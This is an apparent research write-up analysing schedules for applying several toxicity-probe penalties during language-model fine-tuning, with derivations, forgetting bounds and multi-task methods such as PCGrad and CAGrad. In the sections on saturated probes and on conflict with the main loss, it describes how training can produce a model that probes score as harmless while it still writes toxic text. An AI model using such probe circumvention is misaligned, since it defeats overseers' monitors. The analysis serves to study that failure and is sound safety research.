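The main objective drops out of the comparison between schedules, so it is left out here, and λ is set to 1. The first-order part, −α · (g_1 + g_2), is the same for two averaged steps and for either order of the two penalties. Using one penalty twice gives −2α · g_1 or −2α · g_2 instead, and the mean of these two is again −α · (g_1 + g_2). The α² terms are:

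| Penalties used | α² term |
|---|---|
| Average, twice | ¼ · (H_1 + H_2)(g_1 + g_2) |
| 1, then 2 | H_2 · g_1 |
| 2, then 1 | H_1 · g_2 |
| 1, then 1 | H_1 · g_1 |
| 2, then 2 | H_2 · g_2 |

Random switching chooses each of the last four rows with equal probability. The mean of those rows equals the first row, so random switching adds noise but has the same expected movement as averaging, up to second order.

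Using each penalty once, in random order, gives the mean of the second and third rows instead. Subtracting the first row leaves

```
¼ α² · (H_2·g_1 + H_1·g_2 − H_1·g_1 − H_2·g_2)
    = −¼ α² · (H_1 − H_2)(g_1 − g_2)
    = −(α²/8) · ∇ ‖g_1 − g_2‖²
```

The last line means that the model drifts towards parameters where the two penalties have more similar gradients. The result applies to a version of round robin that reshuffles the order at the start of every cycle.

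Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, provide a way to check this formula. They studied ordinary training in which a developer uses every batch once per pass through the data. On average over all orders, and for a small learning rate, they found that such training follows the smooth downhill path of a modified loss:

```
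C + (α/4) · ‖∇C‖² + (α/4) · mean of ‖∇C_i − ∇C‖²
```

Here C is the average loss and C_i is the loss on batch i. The first extra term also appears when each step uses all the data. The second, which penalizes differences between the batches' gradients, appears only when the data is split into batches.

If we replace the batches with two penalties, the last mean becomes ¼ · ‖g_1 − g_2‖². Two gradient descent steps on (α/4) times this quantity move the parameters by −(α²/8) · ∇‖g_1 − g_2‖², which matches the result above. With more than two penalties, the drift reduces the average squared distance of the penalty gradients from their mean.

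### Fixed orders

Round robin normally keeps the same order in every cycle, which adds another term. Using penalty 1 before penalty 2 instead of after it changes the final parameters by

```
α² · (H_2 · g_1 − H_1 · g_2)
```

This quantity is called the Lie bracket of the two update directions. *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* is one of several recent works to use it, and *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* tested it numerically.

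*Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured a difference between two orders that was 0.99 to 1.00 times the predicted one for learning rates up to 0.01. The explanation in *First-Order Predictable but Pairwise Fragile* (2026) is that the second task starts from a point the first has already shifted. According to *The Geometry of Sequential Learning* (2026), the formula also holds when training changes only some of the parameters.

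Dherin (2023), in *Implicit biases in multitask and continual learning*, conjectures that a large Lie bracket may be linked to catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills as it learns new ones. The conjecture concerns tasks learned one after another, and the effect should be milder for penalties that are applied repeatedly. With two penalties, reversing the order only shifts the starting point of the same alternating sequence, so it has little lasting effect. With three or more, orders such as 1-2-3 and 1-3-2 produce different cycles, and the choice between them can influence the whole run.

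A developer can remove the influence of the order without extra computation, either by reshuffling the order every cycle, so that its influence averages out, or by reversing the order every second cycle (1-2-3, then 3-2-1). Smith and colleagues point out that reversing the order of the batches in the second of two passes cancels the order-dependent part of the second-order term.

### Reptile, Fish and Sequential Reptile

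Several training methods deliberately use sequential steps to make gradients agree. *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* (Nichol, Achiam and Schulman, 2018) introduced Reptile, the earliest of the three discussed here, to find starting parameters from which a model can learn new tasks quickly. Reptile picks a task, takes several gradient steps on it, and then moves the starting parameters part of the way towards the result. Nichol and colleagues showed that the second-order term increases the inner product between gradients from different batches of the same task. When this inner product is positive, a step that helps with one batch also helps with the other.

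Fish, introduced in *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021), applies the idea across data sources, or domains. It takes one step per domain in random order, then moves the original parameters part of the way towards the result. If it moved them all the way, Fish would be the same as round robin with a reshuffled order. In a small artificial test, ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on the training domains but 57% on a new one, because it relied on features that were useful only in particular domains. Fish reached 93% on both.

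*Sequential Reptile* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2021) draws a task at random for each inner step, much like random switching. Compared with ordinary multi-task training, it raised the average F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 76.5 to 78.5 on question answering in nine languages and from 82.9 to 87.5 on name recognition in twelve languages.

Lee and colleagues attribute these gains to better agreement between the tasks' gradients. But their derivation compares several small steps with one large step from the same starting point, and several small averaged steps also increase the agreement. The table of α² terms shows that independent random draws have no expected advantage over small averaged steps at second order. The gains may instead come from moving only part of the way after each round, or from noise or higher-order effects.

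The choice of comparison also explains an apparent contradiction with Dherin, who finds that joint training on two tasks slightly favours gradients that point in opposite directions. Dherin compares joint training with a perfectly smooth downhill path, while Nichol and colleagues compare sequential steps with the gradient at the starting point. In both analyses, taking each task once in random order favours agreement between the tasks' gradients more than averaging does.

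### Saturated probes

The gradients can be more similar even when the probes disagree about toxicity, because ‖g_1 − g_2‖² is also small when both gradients are close to zero. This happens when the probes saturate, meaning that their outputs are near 0 or 1. If the penalty is the probe's output and both outputs move from 0.5 to 0.01 or to 0.99, with nothing else changing, the squared difference falls by a factor of more than 600.

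The drift can therefore push training towards a model that both probes classify as harmless with high confidence, even if it still writes toxic text. It can even push towards a model that both classify as toxic with high confidence, although the ordinary gradient of the penalty pushes the other way. The penalty log(1 + e^s) does not saturate at high scores, but it still does at low ones.

Shi and colleagues raise a similar objection to IGA, which minimizes the variance of gradients across domains. If ordinary training already finds the best solution for every training domain, all the gradients are zero, so IGA has no variance to reduce. Fish's inner product does not have this weakness, because two zero gradients score no better than two unrelated ones. But reshuffled round robin differs from averaging by a variance penalty like IGA's, so Fish's results are weak evidence that round robin would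 make probes harder to evade.

### The size of the drift

At the learning rates typical of fine-tuning, the drift is probably small. If two gradients have length 1 and a cosine of 0.25, the drift under plain gradient descent is at most about 0.19 · α · κ times as large as the first-order movement, where κ is the greatest rate at which g_1 − g_2 can change as the parameters move. With κ = 10, chosen only for illustration, and a learning rate of 0.0001, the drift is at most about 0.02% of the first-order movement.

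Smith and colleagues found a clear benefit from the corresponding effect in image classification. When they weakened the effect by taking 16 smaller steps on each batch instead of one, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% to 88.8%. But their conditions were very different. Their best learning rate was 1/64 (about 0.016), at which the same formula gives 3%. They also trained for 6,400 passes through the data, compared with one for Wehner and Fritz, so a weak drift had a long time to accumulate.

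The drift could matter more with a large penalty weight. Under plain gradient descent, λ multiplies both the penalty's gradient and its curvature, so the drift grows as λ² while the penalty's first-order movement grows as λ. At λ = 1000, the 0.02% figure would become 19%, and the approximation would start to be unreliable.

The drift is harder to estimate for Adam because Adam rescales every gradient, so its learning rates are not directly comparable with those of plain gradient descent. *The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) derives a more complicated correction for Adam, with one term for the full dataset and five for the noise from batches. For either optimizer, a rough estimate of the drift comes from how much a single step changes the penalties' gradients. If those gradients take about a thousand steps to change substantially, the drift should be around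 a thousandth of the total movement.

With frequent switching, the drift and the order term are the only effects considered here that distinguish round robin from both other schedules. This fits Wehner and Fritz's results, in which averaging and random switching performed about equally and round robin did better. But it is only weak evidence that these effects explain the difference, because the drift is probably tiny at low penalty weights and more similar gradients do not guarantee less toxic text.

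## How long to use one penalty before switching

Round robin can be two quite different procedures, depending on how long each penalty is used before switching. If the penalty changes at every batch, the model has no time to adapt to any single penalty, and training resembles averaging apart from small second-order effects from the switching. If each penalty stays in use for hundreds of batches, the model can adapt to it thoroughly, then lose some of that progress while it trains against the next. Wehner and Fritz do not report which version they used.

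Random switching almost always behaves like round robin with fast switching. With ten penalties, it uses each one for an average of 1.1 batches in a row, and 99% of the time a penalty returns within 44 batches.

### How one correction undoes another

Two linear constraints are enough to show what can go wrong with long blocks. Let u₁ and u₂ be vectors of length 1 with cosine c, and suppose the developer wants both u₁ · x and u₂ · x to be zero. Each block moves x the shortest distance that satisfies one constraint:

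```
                        u₁ · x      u₂ · x
start                   v           0
after a block on 1      0           −c · v
after a block on 2      c² · v      0
```

After each switch, correcting one constraint violates the other by a fraction c of the correction, so a full cycle shrinks the violation to c² times its previous size. At c = 0.25, each cycle leaves 1/16 of the violation, and less than half a percent remains after two cycles. At c = 0.9, each cycle leaves 81%, and it takes 22 cycles to get below one percent.

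Nearly orthogonal probes therefore hardly disturb each other, but each needs its own blocks. Near-duplicate probes settle slowly, but the first block removes most of the violation of both constraints, so only a small violation remains for later blocks. If both constraints start with a violation of 1, the first block leaves a violation of 1 − c in the other, which is 0.75 at c = 0.25 but only 0.1 at c = 0.9.

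Probe penalties also differ from this example because they are one-sided, so a score below the target isn't penalized. If the cosine is positive, lowering one score also lowers the other, which needs no correction. The c² rate applies to one-sided penalties only when the cosine is −c, and the weights of the toxicity probes had only positive cosines.

The example is a small case of the Kaczmarz method, a procedure from 1937 that solves a system of linear equations by satisfying one at a time. Yu and Diakonikolas (2026), in *Tight Convergence Bounds for the Classical Kaczmarz Method*, proved that each cycle multiplies the squared distance to the solution by at most

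```
S / (S + σ²)
```

where S is the sum of the squared cosines over all pairs of constraints and σ² is the smallest positive eigenvalue of the matrix of cosines. For ten constraints with pairwise cosines of 0.25, this guarantees a reduction of at least 21% per cycle. With cosines of 0.9, it guarantees only 0.3%.

Yu and Diakonikolas also explain why a fixed order beats a random one when the constraints are weakly correlated. Ten orthogonal constraints need exactly one cycle in a fixed order, whereas ten random draws would miss any given constraint 35% of the time.

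### Bounds on forgetting

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analysed the same process with whole datasets, or tasks, in place of single constraints. The model is a vector w of d weights. Its loss on task m is ‖X_m w − y_m‖², where X_m holds the inputs and y_m the correct outputs. The model trains on one task until the loss reaches zero, then moves to the next without access to the earlier data. Forgetting after n blocks is the loss averaged over the tasks from those n blocks. The analysis assumes that some w fits every task perfectly, and scales the problem so that forgetting lies between 0 and 1.

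For two alternating tasks separated by a single angle with cosine c, forgetting is at most

```
½ · c^(2(n−1)) · (1 − c²)
```

After one cycle (n = 2), forgetting is worst when the tasks are 45 degrees apart, where it can be up to 0.125. After ten cycles, the worst angle is about 13 degrees and forgetting is at most 0.009. Forgetting is therefore greatest at first for moderately similar tasks, but it fades most slowly for nearly identical ones.

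A single pass through many tasks can be far worse. Evron and colleagues constructed sequences in which forgetting approaches 1 as the number of tasks grows. In a simplified version, each task's solutions form a line through the joint solution, and each line is 0.9 degrees from the previous one. Each block moves the model to the next line and only slightly closer to the joint solution. After 100 moves, the model is still 99% as far from the joint solution as it was after the first task, but it has turned 90 degrees around it and gets the first task almost completely wrong. The full construction places most of the tasks close to the first, so the model fails nearly all of them.

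Repeating the tasks in a cycle or drawing them at random rules this out. In the table, K is the number of tasks and n is the number of blocks. The rank of a task is the number of independent constraints it imposes. The largest rank is r_max and the average is r_avg. C is a constant that differs between rows. The bounds for random orders apply to expected forgetting.

| Order | Year | Upper bound on forgetting |
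|---|---|---|
| Fixed cycle (K ≥ 3, n > K²) | 2022 | min( K²/√n, K²(d − r_max)/(2n) ) |
| Random, with repetition | 2022 | 9(d − r_avg)/n |
| Random, with repetition | 2025 | C · min( 1/n^(1/4), √(d − r_avg)/n, √(K · r_avg)/n ) |
| Random, each task once | 2025 | C · min( 1/K^(1/4), (d − r_avg)/K ) |
| Random, with repetition | 2026 | C/n |

*From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (Evron, Levinstein and colleagues, 2025) derived the 2025 bounds by showing that training on one task to convergence is equivalent to a single gradient step on a modified loss, so the theory of SGD applies. Its bound for orders without repetition was the first to show that random order alone prevents catastrophic forgetting in a long enough sequence. *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) then proved the best possible rate for random orders with repetition, C/n,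 which doesn't depend on the number of weights or tasks.

With a handful of penalties, some of these bounds are too loose to be of much use. For ten tasks, K²/√n drops below 1 only after 10,000 blocks, or 1,000 full cycles. The 2025 bound for random orders is more useful. For ten tasks with one constraint each, it limits expected forgetting after 100 blocks to about 0.05, with forgetting measured as half the squared error.

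This doesn't prove that a random order is better for ten penalties. Evron and colleagues also showed that the worst-case forgetting for a fixed cycle of K tasks is at least K²/(24e · n). With 128 tasks this bound is about 251/n, and in their simulation of such a case, the random order led to less forgetting. With ten tasks the bound is only about 1.5/n, too low to show a difference between the two orders.

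### Choosing the next penalty by its current size

A developer could also choose each new penalty according to the model's current state. Tsipory, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?*, studied two greedy rules of this kind. One picks the task whose solutions are farthest from the current weights, and the other the task with the highest current loss. The second rule resembles worst-case use, except that each choice lasts for a whole block.

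The argument for greedy orders is geometric. When training moves the weights to the nearest solution of a task, the squared distance to the joint solution falls by the square of the distance moved. Longer moves therefore make more progress, and moves between dissimilar tasks tend to be longer. On 50 random regression tasks and on 50 image-classification tasks, both greedy rules reduced the average error faster than a random order did. The highest-loss rule worked just as well with losses estimated from 1% of the data.

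However, a greedy order can fail if it uses each task only once. Tsipory and colleagues constructed sets of d − 1 tasks, for any d of at least 30, on which both rules leave an average loss of at least 1/8 − 1/(4d), so adding tasks doesn't bring the loss to zero. For random orders, they cite a bound of 13/√n, with or without repetition, which does go to zero. Allowing the farthest-task rule to repeat tasks also fixes the problem and gives a bound of C/n^(1/3). A hybrid that starts greedily and changes to a random order once the moves become short has the same kind of guarantee as a random order. In their tests, its speed was between those of the greedy and random orders.

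The evidence is mixed on whether neighbouring tasks should be dissimilar. *Formalizing Forgetting* (2026) reports an experiment with two similar tasks and four dissimilar ones, in which forgetting increased as the two similar tasks moved further apart in the sequence. The question is less pressing for safety penalties, because training normally returns to each penalty many times. It would matter if the blocks were so long that each penalty had only one turn.

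### When the main loss never stops

Fine-tuning with penalties only partly meets the assumptions behind these bounds. Language models are not linear in their parameters, although a linear approximation may be reasonable if fine-tuning changes the parameters only slightly. The proofs also assume that each block ends at the nearest solution. Plain gradient descent finds this solution in linear regression, but Adam generally does not.

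The assumption of a joint solution is plausible for the penalties alone, because ten linear probes constrain only a few of an activation's many dimensions. A conflict with the main loss is more likely, because the model may predict toxic comments best with activations that the probes score as toxic. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) analyses SGD on random draws from a set of convex losses. When the losses have no common minimum, its bound gains a term proportional to α · σ², where α is the learning rate and σ² is the average squared gradient of the individual losses at the best compromise. Lowering the learning rate shrinks this term, but training for longer does not.

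Training each block to convergence is also unrealistic. A short block ends before convergence, and a long one settles on a compromise between its penalty and the main loss. During a block, the main loss can also push the scores of the unused probes back up, whereas in the regression theory only training on later tasks affects an earlier one.

A simple model shows how much this could matter. Suppose ten probes have independent scores between 0 and 1. At every batch, the main loss closes 0.1% of the gap between each score and 1, and the penalty in use closes 1% of the gap between its own score and 0. Averaging gives each penalty a tenth of that strength, so every score settles at 0.5. Once round robin has settled into a steady pattern, the scores at the end of a block are:

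| Block length | Probe just used | Highest score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

Blocks of 1,000 suppress the latest probe's score very well but leave most of the others near their original level, so a developer who checked only the latest probe would get a misleadingly good result. This effect disappears if the main loss does not depend on the probe scores, because nothing then pushes them back up.

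The percentages in this model are only illustrative, but *FOREVER* (2026) measured forgetting in a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B. As the model learned new language tasks, its loss on earlier tasks rose by 0.0023 per step over the first 60 steps, 0.0018 over the next 60 and 0.0010 over the 60 after that. With ten penalties, a block length of seven already leaves each penalty unused for 63 batches between turns. The effects of a penalty may fade at a different speed from knowledge of a task, so a developer should measure the fading directly by recording all ten probe scores throughout training. If the scores of unused probes climb between their turns, the blocks are too long.

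### ATE-SG: alternating by epoch

One tested method, *ATE-SG* (Bellavia, Della Santa and Papini, 2025), alternates over long blocks, but between groups of parameters rather than between losses. It trains networks with a shared trunk and a separate branch for each task. It updates only the trunk for a set number of epochs (passes through the training data), then only the branches for the same number. This saves memory, and the branch phase also needs less computation because backpropagation can stop before it reaches the trunk.

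Bellavia and colleagues compared blocks of 1, 10 and 100 epochs with ordinary training, using 11 random seeds per setting. They trained one network to identify both which quadrant a point was in and whether it was inside a circle. Average accuracy was 99.77–99.83% on the first task and 99.66–99.68% on the second, whatever the block length. Performance was also roughly equal in a second experiment, on 63,000 wireless signals.

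These results do not show that it is safe to train with one penalty for a long block. Every ATE-SG update uses the sum of all the task losses, so no objective is absent long enough for the network to forget it.

Even so, the block length affected how the loss behaved during training. With blocks of one epoch, the loss fluctuated less than in ordinary training, while with blocks of ten it spiked about every ten epochs. The spikes did not affect the final accuracy, partly because the training procedure restored the weights with the best validation loss. Anyone using long blocks could likewise save the model at several points in the cycle and keep the version with the lowest average of all the penalties on held-out data.

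## What multi-task learning shows about conflicting objectives

Multi-task learning, like training with several penalties, requires choosing between adding up all the losses at every step and using them in turn. Researchers have tried far more methods on this problem than on safety monitors, and many aim to stop one task's gradient from undoing progress on another.

The results give little reason to expect that a clever schedule will help with penalties. In careful comparisons, a plain sum of the losses does about as well as more complicated methods, and some of the gains from alternating between tasks may come from the extra optimizer steps. Penalties from similar probes may also not conflict.

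### PCGrad and CAGrad

Much of the idea of repairing conflicting gradients comes from *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, by Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020). They argue that conflict does the most damage when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply. The larger gradient then dominates the update, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less, and harm the other more, than the gradients alone would indicate.

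Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), has three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of each task separately.
2. Compare each gradient g_i with the other tasks' gradients in random order. Whenever g_i · g_j is negative, remove the part of g_i that points against g_j:

```
g_i ← g_i − (g_i · g_j / ‖g_j‖²) · g_j
```

3. Add up the modified gradients and pass the sum to the optimizer.

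Suppose a model has two parameters, the main loss has the gradient (−3, 4) and a penalty with λ = 1 has the gradient (1, 0). Their inner product is −3 and their cosine is −0.6, so they conflict. PCGrad changes both:

```
penalty:   (1, 0)  + (3/25) · (−3, 4)  =  (0.64, 0.48)
main:      (−3, 4) + (3/1)  · (1, 0)   =  (0, 4)

PCGrad sum:   (0.64, 4.48)
plain sum:    (−2, 4)
```

For a small learning rate α, a step lowers each loss by α times the inner product of its gradient with the update. The plain sum lowers the main loss by 22α but raises the penalty by 2α. PCGrad lowers the main loss by 16α and the penalty by 0.64α.

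Both objectives now improve, but their total falls by 16.64α instead of 20α. PCGrad can still reduce the total more when steps are large, because a large step along the plain sum of the gradients may overshoot. Yu and colleagues prove that one PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than an ordinary step if the conflict, curvature and learning rate are all large enough. Their condition requires a learning rate of at least 2/L, which is twice the largest rate their convergence proof allows, where L limits how fast the gradient of the total loss can change.

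*Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduces CAGrad, which looks for the update d that most helps the worst-off task while staying close to the average gradient g_0. It maximizes the smallest of the inner products g_i · d, subject to ‖d − g_0‖ ≤ c · ‖g_0‖. At c = 0 this is ordinary gradient descent on the average loss, and a larger c allows more protection for the worst-off task. In the example, CAGrad with c = 0.5 changes the average gradient from (−1, 2) to about (0.12, 2), just enough to stop the penalty from rising. Liu and colleagues prove that CAGrad still converges to a stationary point of the average loss for any c below 1. PCGrad, in contrast, can stop earlier, at a point where two gradients are exactly opposed.

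### Recent comparisons

PCGrad and CAGrad now mostly serve as baselines for newer methods. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (Jeong and Yoon, 2025) tests both on three image datasets, where one model predicts several properties of each picture, such as depth and edges. The scores below are average percentage differences from training a separate network for each task, so zero means that the shared network performs as well on average as separate ones. The last row is the paper's own method.

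| Method | NYUD-v2 (4 tasks) | PASCAL-Context (5 tasks) | Taskonomy (11 tasks, ViT-B model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain joint training | −6.54 | −9.06 | −6.35 |
| PCGrad | −5.70 | −8.58 | −5.22 |
| CAGrad | −5.10 | −7.46 | −8.34 |
| Selective Task Group Updates | −2.58 | −6.24 | −0.64 |

PCGrad improved on joint training by 0.5 to 1.1 points. CAGrad did better than PCGrad on the first two datasets but worse than joint training on the third. Other methods were even less consistent. For example, Nash-MTL, which treats the update as a bargaining problem between tasks, scored −3.14 on NYUD-v2 and −31.91 on PASCAL-Context.

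A variant of PCGrad also had uneven benefits on simulated robots. In *Dynamic Soft Embodiment Grouping for Cross-Embodiment Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fakhari Zavareh, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained one walking policy on recorded data from 16 simulated robots. They put similar robots into fixed groups and updated the policy on one group at a time. Adding the PCGrad variant raised the average return (the total reward per episode) from 48.3 to 48.7, a tiny gain compared with the standard deviation of 5.9 between seeds without it. Adding it to their best method lowered the return from 52.8 to 50.4 on the same data but raised it from 53.8 to 55.3 on another dataset.

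### Plain sums

A more basic objection is that earlier studies may have compared the new methods with a badly tuned baseline. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tests a plain sum of the task losses against PCGrad, three other methods that alter gradients, and random loss weighting. The tests cover a two-task digit benchmark, a face dataset with 40 attributes, street scenes, and simulated robot tasks in sets of 10 and 50.

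They also trained the plain sum with the usual regularization for single-task training, including dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, a penalty on large weights, and early stopping. For the face and street datasets, they tuned the strength of the weight penalty for the other methods as well. In the image experiments, they selected models on validation data and reported results on separate test data, whereas several earlier papers had reported validation results.

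None of the methods consistently beat the plain sum, and most took longer to run. On the face dataset, an epoch with PCGrad took roughly 35 times as long as one with the plain sum. With 50 robot tasks, a plain-sum run took about 15 hours and a PCGrad run more than a week. Yu and colleagues had reported that PCGrad did more than 30 percentage points better in reinforcement learning. Kurin and colleagues think the plain sum did badly in that work because the tasks' rewards were on different scales.

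They offer a partial explanation for why the special methods had looked useful. Without regularization, minimizing the plain sum quickly drove the training loss of each of the 40 face tasks towards its minimum, so the objectives could be optimized together, but the model then overfitted. The special methods delayed this overfitting, much as a penalty on large weights does.

GradDrop, another of the methods, randomly discards parts of the gradients depending on whether the tasks disagree about the sign. When Kurin and colleagues replaced it with a version that ignores the signs, the results on the face dataset hardly changed. At least on that dataset, the benefit seems to have come from the randomness rather than from handling conflict between tasks.

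The experiments do not show that all the methods are equal, because the face results come from three runs per method and overlapping confidence intervals can hide modest differences. Kurin and colleagues also accept that the plain sum may do worse in settings they did not test. But anyone who proposes a more complicated schedule should first compare it with a well-tuned average.

### Random weights

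If randomness helps, a developer could add it directly. In *Reasonable Effectiveness of Random Weighting*, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2021) drew new task weights at every training step. Their method, random loss weighting, samples one number per task from a normal distribution and converts the numbers into positive weights that add up to 1. Each task has the same weight on average, so this is a noisy version of averaging.

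On NYUv2, an indoor-scene dataset with three tasks, random weights improved performance by 1.04% over equal weights. Only two of twelve published methods did better, including CAGrad at 1.36%. PCGrad scored 0.16% below equal weights. On two language problems that each treated four languages as separate tasks, random weights raised the average accuracy from 90.00 to 90.25 and the average F1 score from 90.53 to 90.90.

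Lin and colleagues argue that the extra noise helps training escape narrow minima, which tend to generalize poorly. This argument fits the regularization explanation, especially on NYUv2, which has only 795 training images. It also suggests that random weights help less once a developer regularizes properly. Kurin and colleagues found that random loss weighting did not consistently beat the plain sum of the losses.

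One variant of random weighting gives all the weight to a single task at each step, which is the same as random switching. Over eight runs on NYUv2, this variant did slightly better than the usual random weights but varied more between runs. On the face dataset with 40 tasks, the usual random weights converged about as fast as equal weights, but this variant converged more slowly.

The amount of noise explains why. With K tasks, the standard deviation of a task's weight under random switching is √(K − 1) times its average. This ratio is 1.4 for three tasks and 6.2 for 40, compared with only about 1.2 for 40 tasks under the usual random weights. For ten penalties, random switching gives a ratio of 3. A developer who wants some randomness can therefore get it with much less noise by randomly varying the weights of all the penalties instead of using one at a time. With linear probes, this adds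 almost no computation.

### Updating tasks in turn

Other researchers have deliberately separated the tasks. Pascal and colleagues (2021), as summarized by Fakhari Zavareh and colleagues, alternated between updates for individual tasks. They found that an optimizer with a running average carries one task's gradients into the next task's step, and they proposed a separate optimizer state for each task, as AdaTask later did. They also put tasks into random groups, which reduces computation but separates the tasks less.

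Jeong and Yoon choose the groups by measuring which tasks help each other. Their algorithm, Selective Task Group Updates, works as follows:

1. Start with each task in its own group.
2. For every batch, go through the groups in random order. Update the model on the losses of one group, then run the same batch through the model again before moving to the next.
3. After each update, measure every task's "affinity" with the group that has just trained. This is 1 minus the ratio of the task's new loss to its old one, so it is positive if the update helped.
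4. Keep a running average of these affinities, and use it to put tasks that help each other into the same group for the next batch.

On Taskonomy with a larger model (ViT-L), joint training scored −8.65. Updating each of the 11 tasks separately gave −2.48, and selective grouping gave −1.42. Reversing the order of the groups made almost no difference (−1.44, compared with −1.41).

These gains are large, but the methods also take different numbers of optimizer steps. Joint training takes one step per batch, separate updates take 11, and selective grouping averages about 1.8 with this model. More steps on the same data can improve a model even if every step uses the same tasks.

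The robot experiments include the control needed to tell these explanations apart. Fakhari Zavareh and colleagues ran each method with five seeds, always with the Adam optimizer:

| Update rule | Steps per batch | Mean return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all robots | 1 | 41.89 | 2.15 |
| One group chosen at random | 1 | 31.62 | 7.98 |
| Four fixed groups in turn | 4 | 48.28 | 5.88 |
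| Same mean gradient, four times | 4 | 49.79 | 2.89 |
| Four changing groups in turn | 4 | 52.79 | 2.13 |

Taking fixed groups in turn beat the average by 6.4 points. But repeating one mean gradient four times did at least as well, although it gave no group a step of its own. Most of the apparent benefit of sequential updates therefore seems to come from the additional steps. (The mean in that row weights the robots slightly differently from the plain average, so the control is not perfect.)

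The last method updates the groups during training and lets every robot contribute to every group. It scored 3 points higher than the repeated mean, a difference of about 1.7 standard errors, so group-specific steps may help. On two other datasets, it did slightly worse than fixed groups.

The first two rows are the closest match to the choice between averaging and random switching, because both take one step per batch. Random switching did about 10 points worse, or 2.5 standard errors. Part of the gap may arise because choosing among groups with equal probability gives a robot in a large group less weight than one in a small group. Still, random switching clearly hurt here, whereas in Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiment it did about as well as averaging.

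### SON-GOKU

SON-GOKU, from Patapati and Noronha (2025), in *Graph Coloring for Multi-Task Learning*, also forms groups but updates only one of them per step. It chooses the groups in four stages:

1. Keep a running average of each task's gradient, and compare all pairs at regular intervals.
2. Draw a graph with one point per task, and connect two tasks if the cosine of their average gradients is below a threshold −τ.
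3. Colour the graph so that no connected tasks share a colour. The algorithm starts with the tasks that have the most conflicts and avoids colours already used by their neighbours.
4. Treat each colour as a group and cycle through the groups, one per training step, until the next comparison.

If no task conflicts with more than Δ others, this method needs at most Δ + 1 colours. Training begins with no connections, so all tasks are in one group and the method starts as ordinary joint training. Patapati and Noronha report that it consistently beat the methods they compared it with on six datasets, and also worked well when combined with PCGrad and AdaTask. They credit much of the improvement to redrawing the graph during training and to averaging the gradients before comparing them.

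Their theoretical argument for taking groups in turn is less convincing. It compares the guaranteed fall in the loss from several group steps with that from one combined step, using the same gradients and step size. But if the gradients stay the same, plain gradient descent reaches the same parameters either way, just as it does with averaging and round robin.

### Conflict between probes

All of these methods adjust for conflict between gradients, so they affect training with several penalties only if the penalties' gradients conflict. Wehner and Fritz's ten toxicity probes had cosines of about 0.17 to 0.33, so none of them conflict in activation space. If their parameter gradients don't conflict either, PCGrad would leave all ten unchanged and SON-GOKU would put them in one group, which in both cases is the same as adding up the penalties.

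The parameter gradients could still conflict, at least on individual batches, but there is no sign of the strong, persistent conflict that these methods were designed to handle. The methods are more promising for penalties on different behaviours. For instance, a penalty on rude replies and one on flattery could easily push a model in opposite directions.

Training with probes would also take more compute under PCGrad, because it needs a separate gradient for each objective. Ten probes and a main loss would require 11 backward passes through the shared parts of the model instead of one.

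### Conflict with the main loss

The penalties are more likely to conflict seriously with the main loss than with each other. In the toxicity experiment, the main loss rewarded the model for predicting toxic comments. None of the three schedules addresses this conflict, because they all include the main loss in every update and differ only in how they apply the penalties.

PCGrad would address it, but it would also largely determine the penalty's strength, which the penalty weight is meant to set. Kurin and colleagues show that PCGrad is equivalent to multiplying each task's gradient by a factor that changes from step to step. In the two-parameter example, it multiplies the penalty gradient by 4 and the main gradient by 1.12. This is the same as raising λ from 1 to about 3.6 and taking a slightly longer step.

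If the developer starts with a different λ, the weight after PCGrad is

```
effective λ = (λ + 3) / (1 + 0.12 · λ)
```

For every positive λ, PCGrad keeps the resulting weight between 3 and about 8.3, the range in which neither objective gets worse. The update leaves the penalty unchanged at the lower limit and the main loss unchanged at the upper limit. Even if the developer sets λ to 0.001, PCGrad removes all of the part of the main gradient that would raise the penalty.

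This protection could backfire with a frozen probe. At a very small λ, the update in the example is close to (0, 4), so the model keeps learning from the toxic comments, but only in the direction that does not affect the probe's score. Fel and colleagues would call this circumvention. The example is only arithmetic with two parameters, but it is a reason to check other monitors before treating a conflict-free update as safe.

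If the main loss conflicts with all ten probes but the probes don't conflict with each other, SON-GOKU's graph needs two colours. Training would instead alternate between a step on the main loss alone and a step on all the penalties together. With plain gradient descent and a small learning rate, these two steps have nearly the same effect as one step on the combined loss.

To see whether these methods are worth trying, a developer can measure the cosine between the main gradient and the averaged penalty gradient on a few dozen batches. If the cosine is rarely negative, there is little conflict to remove. If it is strongly negative throughout training, λ is the first thing to vary, because the balance between the main objective and the penalties matters more than the order of the penalties.

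### Parameters that belong to one task

The theoretical advantage of Selective Task Group Updates also fails to carry over. In Jeong and Yoon's networks, all tasks share an encoder, but each has its own output branch. Their proof considers a task k, a second task that helps it and a third that conflicts with it. If training updates the conflicting task first and then the other two together, task k ends up with a lower loss than after a joint update. With the shared parameters' effects treated as equal, the difference is

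```
loss after sequential updates − loss after a joint update
    ≈ α · ( ‖h_before‖² − ‖h_after‖² )
```

Here h is the gradient of task k's loss with respect to the parameters in task k's own branch, measured before and after the step on the conflicting task. That step raises task k's loss, and Jeong and Yoon argue that this lengthens h. The branch then takes a larger corrective step, which gives sequential training its advantage. There is no advantage when the conflicting task comes last.

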